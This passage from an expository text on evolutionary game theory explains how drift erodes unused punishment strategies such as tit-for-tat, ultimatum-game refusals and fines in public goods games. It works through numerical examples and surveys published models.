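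The effect is also large in the running example, even though its games last only ten rounds on average. With a 1% chance of error on every move, a TFT player earns about 18.3 per game against TFT, and an ALLC player earns about 19.5. ALLC keeps its advantage until it reaches about 93% of the population. Beyond that, TFT does slightly better because it saves the cost of cooperating when it retaliates for an ALLC player's errors. Defectors can invade once ALLC reaches about 62%, almost the same share as without errors, so selection takes the population well past that point. With 100 players and β = 1, ALLC spreads from one mutant to 63 players about one time in ten, compared with one in 63 under drift alone.

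Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, consider an endless game with rare errors, very rare mutations and a very large population. If TFT and ALLD are the only strategies, the population spends practically all its time at TFT in the long run. When they add ALLC, it spends practically all its time at ALLD, the reverse of what they had found possible in 2005.

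The proof compares how likely a mutant is to replace each strategy. However large the population gets, an ALLC mutant's chance of replacing TFT and an ALLD mutant's chance of replacing ALLC both stay above some fixed positive number. The chance that any mutant replaces ALLD shrinks exponentially with population size. A large population therefore leaves the cooperative states, TFT and ALLC, easily and gets stuck in ALLD.

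Adding win-stay, lose-shift stops ALLC from drifting in. A player using this rule who defects by accident against an unconditional cooperator gets a higher payoff and keeps defecting, so ALLC is no longer a neutral mutant. When two players both use the rule, a mistake leads them both to defect for one round and then resume cooperating. With all four strategies available, the population spends almost all its time at win-stay, lose-shift if b/c exceeds 2, and at ALLD if it is lower. TFT never prevails, but it helps to break up populations of defectors. Without it, b/c has to exceed 3 for win-stay, lose-shift to prevail, or somewhat more if selection is strong.

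A second way to avoid vendettas is to forgive some defections at random, as generous TFT strategies do. Baek and colleagues find that these strategies can resist ALLD for a considerable time when cooperating lowers a player's own payoff only slightly. They fail when neutral drift makes players who are close to ALLC more common. Whether errors replace drift with selection therefore depends on how the residents respond to them.

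The first thing to establish about a real population is whether its members make mistakes and how much punishing others reduces their own payoff. If punishing does reduce it, and mistakes are common enough to trigger punishment, the drift calculation gives the wrong timescale, probably one that is much too long.

### Cycles that need no drift

It would be convenient if rising and falling cooperation were itself a sign of drift. But several other processes produce similar cycles.

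Toupo and colleagues find cycles in an infinitely large population, where chance plays no part. In their endlessly repeated game, ALLD always takes over if TFT has any complexity cost and there is no mutation. They then add mutation in one direction only, for instance from TFT to ALLC. For certain combinations of cost and mutation rate, the population settles into a permanent cycle, called a limit cycle. Each of the six possible one-way mutations among the three strategies could produce such a cycle, always in the order ALLD, TFT, ALLC, ALLD.

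Cooperation can therefore keep returning even when punishers steadily turn into unconditional cooperators. But with mutation from TFT to ALLC, even when a limit cycle exists, a population that starts too close to ALLD can still end up at ALLD. When the cost and the mutation rate are both high, ALLD takes over almost regardless of where the population starts. Other values lead to a steady mixture of all three strategies.

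Bladon and colleagues describe another possibility for large but finite populations. In a model without chance, the three strategies may spiral in towards a steady mixture. In a finite population, random births and deaths keep knocking the mixture away from that point, and each time it starts to spiral back. Cooperation and defection therefore keep swinging irregularly and never settle down. Bladon and colleagues call these swings quasi-cycles, and can predict their size and frequency from the mutation rate and other parameters.

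The swings can be irregular. In *Chaos and the evolution of cooperation*, Nowak and Sigmund (1993) simulated a mixed population whose members respond only to the outcome of the previous round. Cooperation sometimes rose and fell periodically and sometimes chaotically, with jumps that looked unpredictable.

To tell whether unused punishment was lost through drift, one has to check which strategies replaced which and whether each new strategy had an advantage when it spread. A graph of cooperation over time cannot distinguish these cases.

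### Tracing each collapse in a simulation

García and van Veelen provide a procedure for working out when drift lets defectors back in, for simulations that do not restrict players to a few chosen strategies. They represent each strategy as a finite automaton, a machine with a list of internal states. Each state specifies a move and the next state for each move the partner might make. TFT needs two states, one in which it cooperates and one in which it defects, and the partner's last move determines which one it is in.

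The simulation starts with a population of defectors. In each generation, the players pair off at random and play a repeated game of random length. The next generation inherits strategies in proportion to their payoffs. A small fraction of players then mutate, and each mutation adds a state to a player's automaton, deletes one, changes the move in a state or redirects a transition. The number of states is unlimited, and a series of mutations can turn any automaton into any other.

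Here TFT can lose punishment in one small step. Changing the move in its second state from "defect" to "cooperate" turns it into ALLC, and so does redirecting the transition that leads to that state. Neither change affects how the player behaves among cooperators.

#### Deciding when the population has moved

Mutants constantly appear and disappear, and most are irrelevant. García and van Veelen therefore describe the population at each moment by the smallest number of strategies that together make up at least 90% of it, listed from most to least common. If 65% of players use strategy A, 30% use B and 5% use C, the description lists A, then B. A transition occurs when this description changes.

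The cut-off is a compromise. If it were close to 100%, every short-lived mutant would count as a transition. At 50%, the procedure would miss stable mixtures of two strategies, because it would register only the more common one.

They then compare payoffs at each step to see whether the newcomer was neutral, advantageous or disadvantageous relative to the strategy it joined. If a population goes from TFT to a mixture of TFT and ALLC, then to ALLC, and then to a mixture of ALLC and ALLD, they count one indirect invasion. A long chain of neutral mutants that ends with an advantageous one also counts as one indirect invasion, because otherwise a single escape from equilibrium could be counted as several. If the last mutant was at a disadvantage but spread anyway, they count the chain as another kind of exit.

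#### Testing whether a strategy is an equilibrium

It also matters whether the population was at a Nash equilibrium before it moved. The algorithm checks this by working out the best possible reply from each of the automaton's states, so it does not need to try each of the infinitely many alternatives that might earn more than the residents.

TFT in the running example shows how this works. Let V₁ be the most that a partner can expect from now on when TFT is about to cooperate, and V₂ the same when TFT is about to defect. The partner can cooperate or defect in either case, so

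V₁ = max(2 + 0.9V₁, 3 + 0.9V₂)

V₂ = max(−1 + 0.9V₁, 0 + 0.9V₂).

The algorithm starts with both values at zero and recalculates them until they stop changing, at V₁ = 20 and V₂ = 17. Since TFT begins by cooperating, the most any strategy can earn against it is 20. TFT earns the same amount against itself, so it passes the test.

ALLC has only one state, and its equation is V = max(2 + 0.9V, 3 + 0.9V). The solution is V = 30, while ALLC earns 20 against itself, so ALLC fails.

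Rounding errors could make two equal payoffs look different. To prevent this, the program plays the best reply it has found against the strategy, plays the strategy against itself, and compares the two totals, which then contain the same errors. The program can only test populations dominated by a single strategy, so the time it records at equilibrium is a minimum.

Tit-for-tat passes the test even though drift can undermine the strategy, because the test only establishes that no single mutant can do better at present. The record of transitions shows how defectors eventually invade such a population.

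#### What the transitions look like

García and van Veelen (2016) used these methods and found that indirect invasions accounted for over 80% of transitions in populations of more than 500, and for up to 100% in populations of 1,000. Large populations also spent almost all of their time at Nash equilibria.

Population size matters because a small population can leave an equilibrium in other ways. A few lucky births may be enough for a strategy to spread even though selection is against it. This hardly ever happens in a large population, so almost the only way out is through a neutral mutant that makes it possible for another strategy to invade. These percentages describe how populations leave an equilibrium, not how long they stay there, and they include escapes from defection as well as from cooperation.

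### How long a simulation has to run

A simulation that stops too early can make cooperation look permanent. One example in García and van Veelen's review of earlier work is a 1993 study by David Fogel, the first to use finite automata for this game. It used populations of 100 and usually ran for 200 generations, with a few runs of up to 1,000. Cooperation emerged from an initial population of defectors, but the runs were too short to check whether it would later collapse.

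That is unsurprising if drift takes about 630 generations, as estimated above. Most runs of 200 generations would then end before defectors had a chance to invade. Even a run of 1,000 might give them only one or two chances, and TFT would survive some of the resulting outbreaks.

The cycle can appear even in short runs, though. In 1987 Axelrod simulated populations of 20 for between 50 and 150 generations, with strategies that could respond to the last three rounds. He saw cooperation collapse into defection and reciprocal strategies take over again. Lindgren found similar cycles in 1991 in runs of up to 90,000 generations, using strategies with a memory of up to five rounds and occasional mistakes in play.

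Whether a run is long enough therefore depends on how often the relevant mutants appear. García and van Veelen use a mutation rate of 1 in 10,000 and a continuation probability of 0.75, with the same b and c as the running example. The threshold x* is then about 56%. If every mutant in a TFT population were an ALLC player, x*/u would be about 5,600 generations. Only some mutants are, so this path would take longer, although others may be open at the same time.

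A run meant to show that punishment lasts should cover many multiples of x*/u. It should record the strategies as well as the average payoff, because the payoff stays the same while ALLC replaces TFT. The run is also worth repeating with different benefit-to-cost ratios, population sizes, intensities of selection and mutation rates, since *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* lists these among the parameters that affect whether cooperation evolves and how long it takes.

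## Judging which way unused responses will drift

The estimate of 630 generations included mutations from TFT to ALLC but not mutations back to TFT, which can keep an unused response from being lost. If mutation restores punishment as often as it removes it, about half of a large population will keep punishing, which is enough to deter ALLD in the running example.

### One instruction that can change both ways

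TFT and ALLC differ in a single instruction, which is either "punish" or "forgive". Suppose a punisher's offspring forgives with probability m, and a forgiver's offspring punishes with probability n. While nobody defects, everyone earns the same, so only mutation and chance change the share x of forgivers. In each generation, mutation adds m(1 − x) to this share and takes away nx. The two balance when

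x = m/(m + n).

If forgiving and punishing mutations are equally common, the ALLC share, x, settles at 0.50. ALLD gains only when x exceeds 0.63, so on average it stays out. If forgiving mutations are twice as common as punishing ones, x settles at 0.67 and ALLD can enter. In general, mutation carries the population past the threshold when m/n, the ratio of the forgiving to the punishing mutation rate, exceeds bδ/c − 1, which is 1.7 here.

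The size of the rates determines how long this takes. With m = 0.002 and n = 0.001, a large population of TFT players reaches 63% ALLC after about 960 generations. If both rates were ten times higher, this would take about a tenth as long.

This steady pull of mutation or error on a response that selection barely affects is called perturbation drift, or simply drift in economics. It moves the response in a particular direction, whereas neutral drift is equally likely to go either way. Both act on the same population, and its size largely determines which matters more. The table, based on a standard approximation to the Moran process, shows how much of the time ALLC would be above 63% if no defectors ever arrived.

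| Population size | Equal rates (m = n = 0.001) | Two-to-one bias (m = 0.002, n = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48% | 64% |
| 10,000 | 12% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 91% |

In a population of 100, mutants are so rare that nearly everyone usually plays the same strategy, either TFT or ALLC. If mutation rates between the two are equal, the population simply spends as much time at one as at the other. In a population of 100,000, chance hardly moves the mixture away from its balance point, so a modest bias in mutation determines whether ALLD can invade.

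The bias depends on how players store and acquire their rules. In the automata that García and van Veelen simulated, one change can stop tit-for-tat from punishing, but a one-state automaton that always cooperates cannot punish until it gains a second state. Among people who learn by imitation, it depends on how they guess at responses they never see. If most of them guess the simplest rule, they will become unconditional cooperators.

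Complicated punishments are at a further disadvantage. Suppose punishment works only if two separate instructions are both right, and mutation changes each equally often in either direction. Each instruction is then right in half of the players, but both are right in only a quarter, less than the 37% needed to deter ALLD.

### Refusing low offers

Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, studied perturbation drift in the ultimatum game. In this game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide it that way; otherwise, both get nothing. Refusing a low offer therefore punishes the proposer but also costs the responder money.

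In this version the sum is 40, offers are whole numbers from 1 to 40, and each responder has a minimum acceptable offer. If every proposer offers 9 and every responder insists on at least 9, nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. The same is true of every other possible offer, so the game has 40 such equilibria. Only the one at 1 is subgame-perfect, which means that every response is a best reply even in situations that never arise. In the others, responders would refuse smaller offers that they would be better off accepting.

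When all offers are 9, a responder who would accept 1 earns the same as one who insists on 9. An offer of 1 is an unreached state, and the refusal is an unused response. To find out whether refusal survives, Gale and colleagues simulated large populations of proposers and responders with a noisy version of the replicator equation. If xᵢ is the share of a population using strategy i, its rate of change is

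(1 − e)xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄) + e(θᵢ − xᵢ).

The first term is selection, as in the ordinary replicator equation, where πᵢ is the strategy's payoff and π̄ is the population's average payoff. The second is perturbation drift, which pulls the strategy's share towards θᵢ, the share it would have if noise alone determined behaviour. The noise level e is the fraction of players who misread the game and learn a strategy suited to some other situation. The TFT example has the same drift term, with e = m + n and θ = m/(m + n).

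In the main simulations, all strategies started equally common, and noise favoured none of them. The table gives the most common offer once the populations had settled.

| Responders' noise | Proposers' noise 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 1% | 2 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

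When responders are at least ten times noisier than proposers, the offer settles at 9 out of 40, or 22.5%. When the two are equally noisy, it settles at 7. If proposers are ten times noisier, the offer falls to 2 or 3, and if they are a hundred times noisier, it falls to 1. The ratio of the two noise levels matters far more than their size, so making both very small does not remove the effect.

Noise among proposers produces occasional low offers. Responders who refuse them lose money, so selection favours those who accept, but noise among responders keeps producing some who refuse. If low offers are rare enough, selection against refusal is weaker than this drift towards refusal, and enough refusers remain to make low offers unprofitable.

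A small number of refusers can be enough to keep offers up. A proposer who offers 9 keeps 31. Offering 8 would leave 32, so the proposer gains from the cut only if fewer than one responder in 32 refuses it. Offering 1 would leave 39, which is a gain if fewer than about 21% refuse. In the simulations that settled at 9, responders refused almost no actual offers. Many would have accepted less, but enough would have refused lower offers to stop proposers from making them.

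The populations behaved much the same for a long time, whether or not refusal was going to last. Gale and colleagues also recorded the most common offer at an earlier point, when the share of each offer had stopped changing in its first five decimal places. It was 7 or 9 at every combination of noise levels, including those where it later fell to 1.

### Why responders might be noisier

The result depends on responders being noisier than proposers, or at least not much less noisy. Gale and colleagues argue that this follows if people take more care when more is at stake. They let each population's noise level vary according to

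noise = K × a/(a + S),

where S is the gap between the best and worst expected payoffs among the available strategies, K is the highest possible noise level, and a determines how quickly noise falls as the stakes rise.

When offers are around 9, a responder can lose about 9 by choosing badly, while a proposer can lose about 31. With a = 1 and K = 0.1, responders' noise is therefore about 0.01 and proposers' about 0.003. The gap widens if offers fall towards 1, because responders can then lose almost nothing. With equal starting shares, all 16 combinations of a and K that Gale and colleagues tried led to an offer of 9.

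The starting point also affects the result. Simulations with a = 1 and K = 0.1 covered all 1,600 combinations of a single initial offer and a single initial minimum demand. The offer almost always settled at 10 if both started at 10 or more, and generally settled at the initial demand if that was below 10. So a population whose responders would all accept 1 at the start did not become willing to refuse low offers.

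Gale and colleagues warn against putting much weight on the figure of about 20%, because it depends on which minimum demands noise produces. The final offer falls if noise produces more demands close to zero and rises if it produces more that are somewhat higher. But concentrating up to 95% of the noise on a demand for an even split, 20, made almost no difference. Responders who insist on 20 lose money whenever they receive the usual offer of 9, so selection keeps them rare. Noise matters most among demands at or below the usual offer, where payoffs hardly differ.

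The link between stakes and noise is also an assumption. *A Model of Evolutionary Drift* instead assumes that a player's noise depends on how many others in the same population use the player's current strategy. This kind of noise can also stabilize equilibria that selection alone leaves vulnerable to drift. Predicting the direction of drift in a real population would require measuring the errors its members make.

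### Drift along a line of equilibria

Binmore and Samuelson (1999), in *Evolutionary Drift and Equilibrium Selection*, analyze this problem in general. In models of learning, equilibria that differ only in their responses to unreached states typically form connected sets, so a population can move gradually from one to another without selection opposing it. The set's stability can depend critically on the perturbations. They therefore argue that a model should include drift explicitly, and they give a sufficient condition for drift to create a stable state near such a set.

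The mechanism is easier to see in a smaller ultimatum game that Gale and colleagues analysed. The proposer makes either a high offer or a low one. The responder always accepts a high offer, which gives each player 2. If the responder accepts a low offer, the proposer gets 3 and the responder gets 1. If the responder refuses it, both get 0.

Let y be the share of responders who would accept a low offer. A low offer earns 3y on average and a high offer earns 2, so high offers are better while y is below two-thirds. When all offers are high, accepters and refusers earn the same, so every mixture with y up to two-thirds is an equilibrium. These mixtures form a line, as the mixtures of TFT and ALLC do.

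Suppose noise pushes both populations towards an even split between their two strategies. Among responders, it pushes y towards one-half, where high offers still pay. Among proposers, it produces low offers, and these give accepters an advantage that pushes y up. If h is the small share of low offers, and e_P and e_R are the noise levels of proposers and responders, the forces balance when

h(2 − 3y) = e_P/2

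h × y(1 − y) = e_R(y − 1/2).

In the first equation, selection removes low offers as fast as noise creates them. In the second, selection adds accepters as fast as noise removes them. Eliminating h gives

e_R/e_P = y(1 − y)/[(2 − 3y)(2y − 1)].

For y between one-half and two-thirds, the right-hand side is at least 3 + 2√2, or about 5.8. If responders are less than 5.8 times as noisy as proposers, the forces cannot balance near the line, and the population ends up with low offers that nearly everyone accepts. If responders are ten times as noisy, there are two balance points, at about 53% and 64% accepters, and the one at 53% is stable. A population close to the line but well above 64% drifts towards low offers.

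The full game is less demanding, since equal noise was enough to sustain an offer of 7. Van Schoor (2017) argues in *Using Minigames to Explain Imperfect Outcomes in the Ultimatum Game* that a minigame explains more when it is explicitly connected to the full game, and finds a separate minigame within the full game for each imperfect equilibrium. Lower offers are easier to stabilize because proposers have more to lose by deviating from them and because mutation moves a larger share of the relevant responders towards the demand that supports the offer.

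Payoffs can also make the noise ratio irrelevant. If a proposer earns 5 instead of 3 from an accepted low offer, low offers become profitable once more than 40% of responders accept them. Noise that pushes responders towards an even split between accepting and refusing then takes the population out of the safe range, however noisy responders are. Refusal could still survive if noise strongly favoured it. The TFT example involves the same comparison, between where drift alone would take the population and the point at which defection becomes profitable.

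Gale and colleagues apply this reasoning to a puzzle from laboratory experiments. People play far from the subgame-perfect equilibrium in the ultimatum game but close to it in the best shot game, where players can contribute to a shared good. In a simplified version, the first player earns 0.4 by contributing. A first player who holds back earns 3.7 if the second player contributes and nothing otherwise. Holding back therefore earns less on average than contributing only if fewer than about 11% of second players would contribute. Noise that leads to an even split cannot keep the share that low.

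The explanation fits the experiments, but Gale and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is hard to refute because one can adjust the noise and starting conditions to suit the data. They also expect rare shocks to move populations to the subgame-perfect equilibrium eventually, but think this would take too long to matter in the available experiments.

The ultimatum results suggest a correction to the TFT example. A few defectors, like the occasional low offers, give selection something to act on. Against ALLD, TFT earns 9 more per game than ALLC. Suppose forgiving mutations are twice as common as punishing ones (m = 0.002 and n = 0.001) and each strategy grows in proportion to its payoff. If mutation keeps about one player in a thousand at ALLD, selection for punishment is just strong enough to hold ALLC at about 63%, and more defectors would hold it lower.

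As punishment weakens and ALLC approaches the threshold, selection removes ALLD more slowly, so a steady supply of new defectors builds up to a larger share of the population. This strengthens selection for TFT. A population that never meets defectors lacks this protection, so only mutation and chance determine whether it keeps punishing.

### When being able to punish has an upkeep cost

In these examples, punishment lowers players' own payoffs only when they use it. An upkeep cost, such as TFT's complexity cost, lowers the payoffs of all players who are able to punish, even if they never do, so selection favours losing the ability.

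Even a small upkeep cost can outweigh balanced mutation. In a large population in the running example, with m = n = 0.001 and everyone earning 2 per round, half of the players forgive when there is no upkeep cost. If being able to punish costs 0.01 per round, or half a percent of a player's earnings, the share of forgivers settles at about 84%. A cost of about 0.002 is enough to raise the share to 63%, the level at which ALLD can enter.

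Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied upkeep costs by charging players for the complexity of their strategies. Each player chooses a finite automaton and pays a fee for each of its internal states, whether or not the state is used. The fee is so small that it affects a player's choice only when average payoffs are equal. Two TFT players never use the state in which TFT defects, so either can drop it and save the fee. TFT is then no longer even a Nash equilibrium, and neither is Grim, for the same reason.

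A threat can survive if the states that carry it out have some other use. Rubinstein compares the loss of unused states to the way institutions and human abilities degenerate without regular use, though this comparison is an illustration and not evidence. He himself calls the fee per state a naive measure of complexity.

#### Putting the punishment state to use

A strategy called tat-for-tit shows how a punishment state can be useful in ordinary play. It starts by defecting and switches to cooperation after its partner defects. It then cooperates until its partner defects again, when it goes back to defecting. Two tat-for-tit players defect once and then cooperate for the rest of the game, so they use both states.

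In the running example, two tat-for-tit players earn 18 each, compared with 20 for two TFT players. They lose 2 because they use the punishment state in the opening round. An ALLC mutant avoids the payoff deduction for one state, but it earns −10 because tat-for-tit keeps defecting against a partner that cooperates from the start. ALLD earns about 14.2 against tat-for-tit, which is also less than the residents earn.

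Binmore and Samuelson (1991), in *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata*, found that a population of tat-for-tit players is evolutionarily viable under a modified definition of stability. They also found that only outcomes with the highest total payoff are viable. In an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma, this means that players cooperate after an opening phase.

But a strategy can use a state without using every instruction attached to it. *Dynamic Stability in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma Played by Finite Automata* (Schlag, 1993) describes a look-alike of tat-for-tit that keeps cooperating even if its partner defects after cooperation has begun. It has the same number of states and the same amount deducted from its payoff for their upkeep, so it is a neutral mutant. The deduction protects tat-for-tit from ALLC but not from this loss of punishment.

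Schlag's example also includes a more selective intruder than ALLD. It defects for the first three rounds, long enough to find out whether its partner punishes. It then cooperates with a partner that does and keeps defecting against one that does not. In the running example, ignoring the small fee for its extra states, it earns about 17.3 against tat-for-tit and 27 against the look-alike, so it can invade once the look-alike makes up about 7% of the population. A similar intruder that defects once and then apologises could enter a TFT population with about 16% ALLC. The 63% threshold applies to ALLD, and intruders that first find out whom they can exploit need far fewer unconditional cooperators.

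Schlag finds that when each state carries a fee and games may end after any round, ALLD is the only pure strategy that belongs to a set of populations that can recover from every small invasion. If the selective intruder already persists at a very low frequency, tat-for-tit also belongs to such a set, provided the games are long enough and the fee is small enough. The intruder keeps selection acting on the unused instruction, because tat-for-tit earns about 13.7 against it and the look-alike loses 9.

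#### Whether complexity costs favour defection

Volij (2001), in *In defense of DEFECT*, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion than Binmore and Samuelson. He proves that ALLD (always defect) is the only stable automaton under the standard definition of evolutionary stability in an endless game. Any cooperative automaton that is a best reply to itself has more than one state, and another automaton of the same size goes through the same sequence of moves whatever its partner does. The best reply to a partner that never responds is to defect, which ALLD does with a single state.

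The two definitions break ties in different orders. Both first compare how a resident and a mutant do against residents. If they tie, Volij next compares their sizes, so a smaller mutant succeeds without further comparison. Binmore and Samuelson next compare how the two do against the mutant, and consider size only if they tie again. Under their definition, an automaton can therefore survive a smaller mutant by doing better against it. TFT fails both tests because it ties with ALLC on every payoff comparison and has one more state.

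Volij also considers players who always switch to a best reply to a sample of the population, choosing at random among equally good ones. If the size of automata is limited, such a population is certain to end up at ALLD. These players respond to any advantage, even that of an automaton with one fewer state. Gale and colleagues point out that their results do not apply to this kind of learning. Drift can preserve a response that slightly lowers a player's payoff only if players react weakly to such small differences.

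In *Supergames Played by Finite Automata with Finite Costs of Complexity*, Cooper (1996) replaced Binmore and Samuelson's tie-breaking rule with a small but definite cost. Many levels of cooperation then became possible, not just the most efficient one. Volij attributes this difference to the definitions of stability rather than the form of the cost.

van Veelen and García (2012), in *In and out of Equilibrium II*, examined what happens as the cost approaches zero. With any positive cost, an equilibrium strategy has no unused states, and ALLD is evolutionarily stable. Yet cooperation did not disappear from their simulations when costs were small. With the same b and c as in the running example, average cooperation rose as the cost per state fell from 0.1 to 0.01 and 0.001, and it approached the level they found without any cost. In games that never end, a cost of 0.1 was already enough to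 reduce cooperation almost to zero.

Paths into cooperation typically need more complicated strategies, while paths out often involve simpler ones. Even a small fitness penalty for complexity therefore makes cooperation harder to establish and easier to lose. When the penalty is very small, though, a mutant that avoids it is almost neutral, and its spread depends more on chance than on the advantage of being simpler.

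The larger the population, the smaller a payoff difference must be to have little effect on drift. In the running example with β = 1 and 100 players, the descendants of one ALLC mutant have a 1.6% chance of growing to 63 players if being able to punish doesn't lower a player's payoff, and a 2.1% chance if it reduces the payoff by 0.01 per round. In a population of 10,000, the same reduction raises the chance of reaching the same share more than sixtyfold, from 0.016% to about 1%. Van Veelen and García likewise found that larger populations cooperated less at a fixed cost of 0.01 per state, partly because they also have more difficulty escaping from ALLD.

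## Punishment in groups with nobody left to punish

A tit-for-tat player punishes by withholding cooperation, so it keeps what it would have contributed. In a larger group, withholding cooperation hurts the other cooperators as much as the defectors. Members can target defectors by fining them, but somebody has to pay to impose the fines. Anyone who cooperates and leaves the fining to others avoids that expense.

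### A group of five

The standard model is the public goods game. In a group of five, each player chooses whether to put 1 into a common pool. The pool triples, and all five share it equally, whether or not they contributed. If everyone contributes, each player gains 2, and if nobody does, each gains 0. But a player who contributes 1 gets back only 0.6 of it, so defecting saves 0.4 whatever the others do.

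Now suppose some players are punishers, who contribute and then pay 0.1 to fine each defector 0.3. Plain cooperators contribute but never fine anyone. If groups form at random from a large population in which a share w are punishers, a defector meets 4w of them on average and pays 1.2w in fines. Defecting doesn't pay if 1.2w is more than 0.4, so deterrence needs more than a third of the others to be punishers. For a group of n, a contribution c, a multiplier r and a fine β, the required share is

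w* = c(1 − r/n)/[(n − 1)β].

A punisher earns less than a plain cooperator because it has to fine defectors. With a share d of defectors, the difference is 4 × 0.1 × d, or 0.4d. That is 0.04 per game when one player in ten defects and 0.004 when one in a hundred does. When nobody defects, the two types earn the same, so plain cooperators are neutral mutants of punishers, as ALLC is of TFT.

By the earlier drift calculation, defectors can return to a population of 100 punishers once about 67 have become plain cooperators. This takes about 670 generations if one birth in 1,000 produces a plain cooperator. Heavier fines add little delay. A fine of 1 deters defectors even when only a tenth of the population punishes, but drift to that level takes about 900 generations instead of 670. No fine could raise the estimate above 1,000 generations, because drift can remove every punisher.

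### Defectors make the loss worse

In the repeated game, an outbreak of defection could restore punishment, because TFT loses less to defectors than ALLC does. Here it does the reverse. Subtracting the population's average payoff from a punisher's leaves

0.8d(2w − 1),

so whenever defectors are present, punishers become rarer if they make up less than half of the population. Below one-third, defectors are also gaining on everyone else. Each process then reinforces the other, and a large population ends up entirely defecting. TFT could recover from a share of just over one in eighteen.

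A trickle of defectors, which helped to preserve TFT, therefore selects against punishers who lose payoff when they fine others. The less they lose, the weaker this selection. *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* offers some evidence from people, who played ten rounds per generation. When punishing cost 1 cent, contributions stayed high. At 2 cents they fell at first and recovered after three or four generations, and at 5 cents they were relatively low after nine. These people still had occasion to punish, so the experiment does not test neutral drift, which begins only when punishment is no longer used.

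### Selection between groups

People punish non-cooperators even in one-off encounters, yet earlier models suggested that altruistic cooperation among non-relatives is stable only in small groups. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) offers an explanation based on selection between groups and a difference between cooperating and punishing.

In the example, a contributor always earns 0.4 less than a defector in the same group, however common contributors are. A punisher in a group with 1% defectors earns only 0.004 less than a plain cooperator. Competition between groups therefore has to offset a disadvantage a hundred times smaller to preserve punishment than to preserve contributions directly. If it preserves punishment, the fines maintain contributions.

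However, competition between groups, like selection within them, does not favor punishers when there are no defectors. A group of punishers and a group of plain cooperators are equally productive until defectors arrive. The group of plain cooperators then declines, and the group of punishers can replace it. This mechanism keeps punishment in the population as a whole because groups that lose it fail, but it does not ensure that any particular group keeps it.

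### Copying the majority

People also copy whatever most others do. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, show that a slight tendency of this kind can hold punishment in place. If p is the share of punishers, their model changes it in each round of imitation by

p(1 − p)[(1 − α)D + α(2p − 1)].

D is the payoff difference between punishing and not punishing, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. α is the strength of conformism relative to copying the successful. The conformist term is positive when more than half punish.

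To maintain contributions without any punishment, α would have to exceed 0.5. Henrich and Boyd consider that implausible, since no useful new practice could then spread. Maintaining punishment takes much less because, among punishers, the only defections are occasional mistakes. The required α is approximately

error rate × cost of punishing / cost of being punished.

With the fines above and a 1% error rate, this is 0.01 × 0.1/0.3, or about 0.003.

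The required α falls further if people also punish those who fail to punish. Failing to punish matters only after someone has defected by mistake, so the occasions for this second level of punishment are rarer still. Each additional level multiplies the required α by the group size times the error rate, here 0.05, so any positive amount of conformism is enough to stabilize punishment at some finite level. Punishment at that level then supports the level below it, and so on down to the contributions themselves.

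Henrich and Boyd's equations leave out chance, and so leave out neutral drift. Suppose nobody makes mistakes and α, the strength of conformism, is 0.01. In a population of 100, the chance that imitators of a single plain cooperator grow to two-thirds of the population is 1.5% without conformism and about 1.25% with it. In a population of 1,000, conformism makes this roughly eight times less likely, and in much larger populations it makes it almost impossible. But conformism favors whichever type is in the majority, so if punishers fall below half the population, it speeds up their decline. Henrich and Boyd note that a population with neither cooperation nor punishment is also stable.

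### When players can stay out

None of this explains how punishers could first spread among defectors, when they would have to fine almost everyone. In *Via Freedom to Coercion*, Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007) found that they could do so in a model where players may abstain. A population of 100 forms random groups of five. Contributions are 1 and triple as before, fines are 1 and cost the punisher 0.3, and abstainers receive a fixed income of 1. Successful strategies spread by imitation, and mutations are rare. The table gives the share of time the population spends at each strategy.

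| Rules | Punishers | Plain cooperators | Defectors | Abstainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has to play | 0% | 0% | 100% | not allowed |
| Players may abstain | 72% | 14% | 5% | 9% |
| Players may abstain, but nobody punishes | not allowed | 39% | 13% | 48% |
| Players may abstain, but punishers fine them for it | 40% | 24% | 8% | 28% |

Abstaining lets a population escape defection. Abstainers earn 1, while defectors earn nothing from each other, so a single abstainer has a 25% chance of replacing a population of defectors. When most players abstain, the few who take part form small groups. In a group of two, a player gets back 1.5 for each 1 contributed, so contributing raises the player's payoff even without punishment. A single punisher or plain cooperator then has a 7% chance of replacing the abstainers.

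Voluntary participation raises the share of punishers by helping the population recover from defection, but it does not make established punishment more stable. A single plain cooperator still has the neutral probability, 1 in 100, of taking over a population of punishers, and a defector then has an 8% chance of taking over the plain cooperators. By the figures in the table, a population that is cooperating at a random moment has about a one in six chance of consisting of plain cooperators, who would not punish a defector.

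Fining people who fail to punish makes little difference in this model. When everyone contributes, nobody can tell a plain cooperator from a punisher, and if mutations are rare, the population almost never contains punishers, plain cooperators and defectors at the same time.

Hauert and colleagues find that punishers can prevail in the compulsory game if mutation is frequent. They attribute this to mutant defectors, which keep punishers active. But cooperators who don't punish earn more than punishers whenever anyone defects, so the result must also depend on mutation supplying new punishers.

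#### Abstainers who affect the group

This escape route depends on abstainers not affecting participants. In *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) let each abstainer add to the shared pool or take from it. They kept the fine, the cost of imposing it and the multiplier that Hauert and colleagues used.

| Abstainer's income | Abstainer's effect on the pool | Result |
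|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 86% punishers |
| 1 | adds 1 | 88% punishers |
| 1 | removes 1 | 13% punishers, 85% abstainers |
| 0.5 | none | 86% punishers |
| 0.5 | adds 1 | 100% defectors |

The last result occurs because abstaining no longer beats defecting, which breaks the cycle. Two defectors in a group with three abstainers would share the 3 that the abstainers add, so each would earn 1.5, compared with an abstainer's 0.5. The population then cannot leave defection. When abstainers remove 1 and earn 1, the population has trouble leaving abstention instead.

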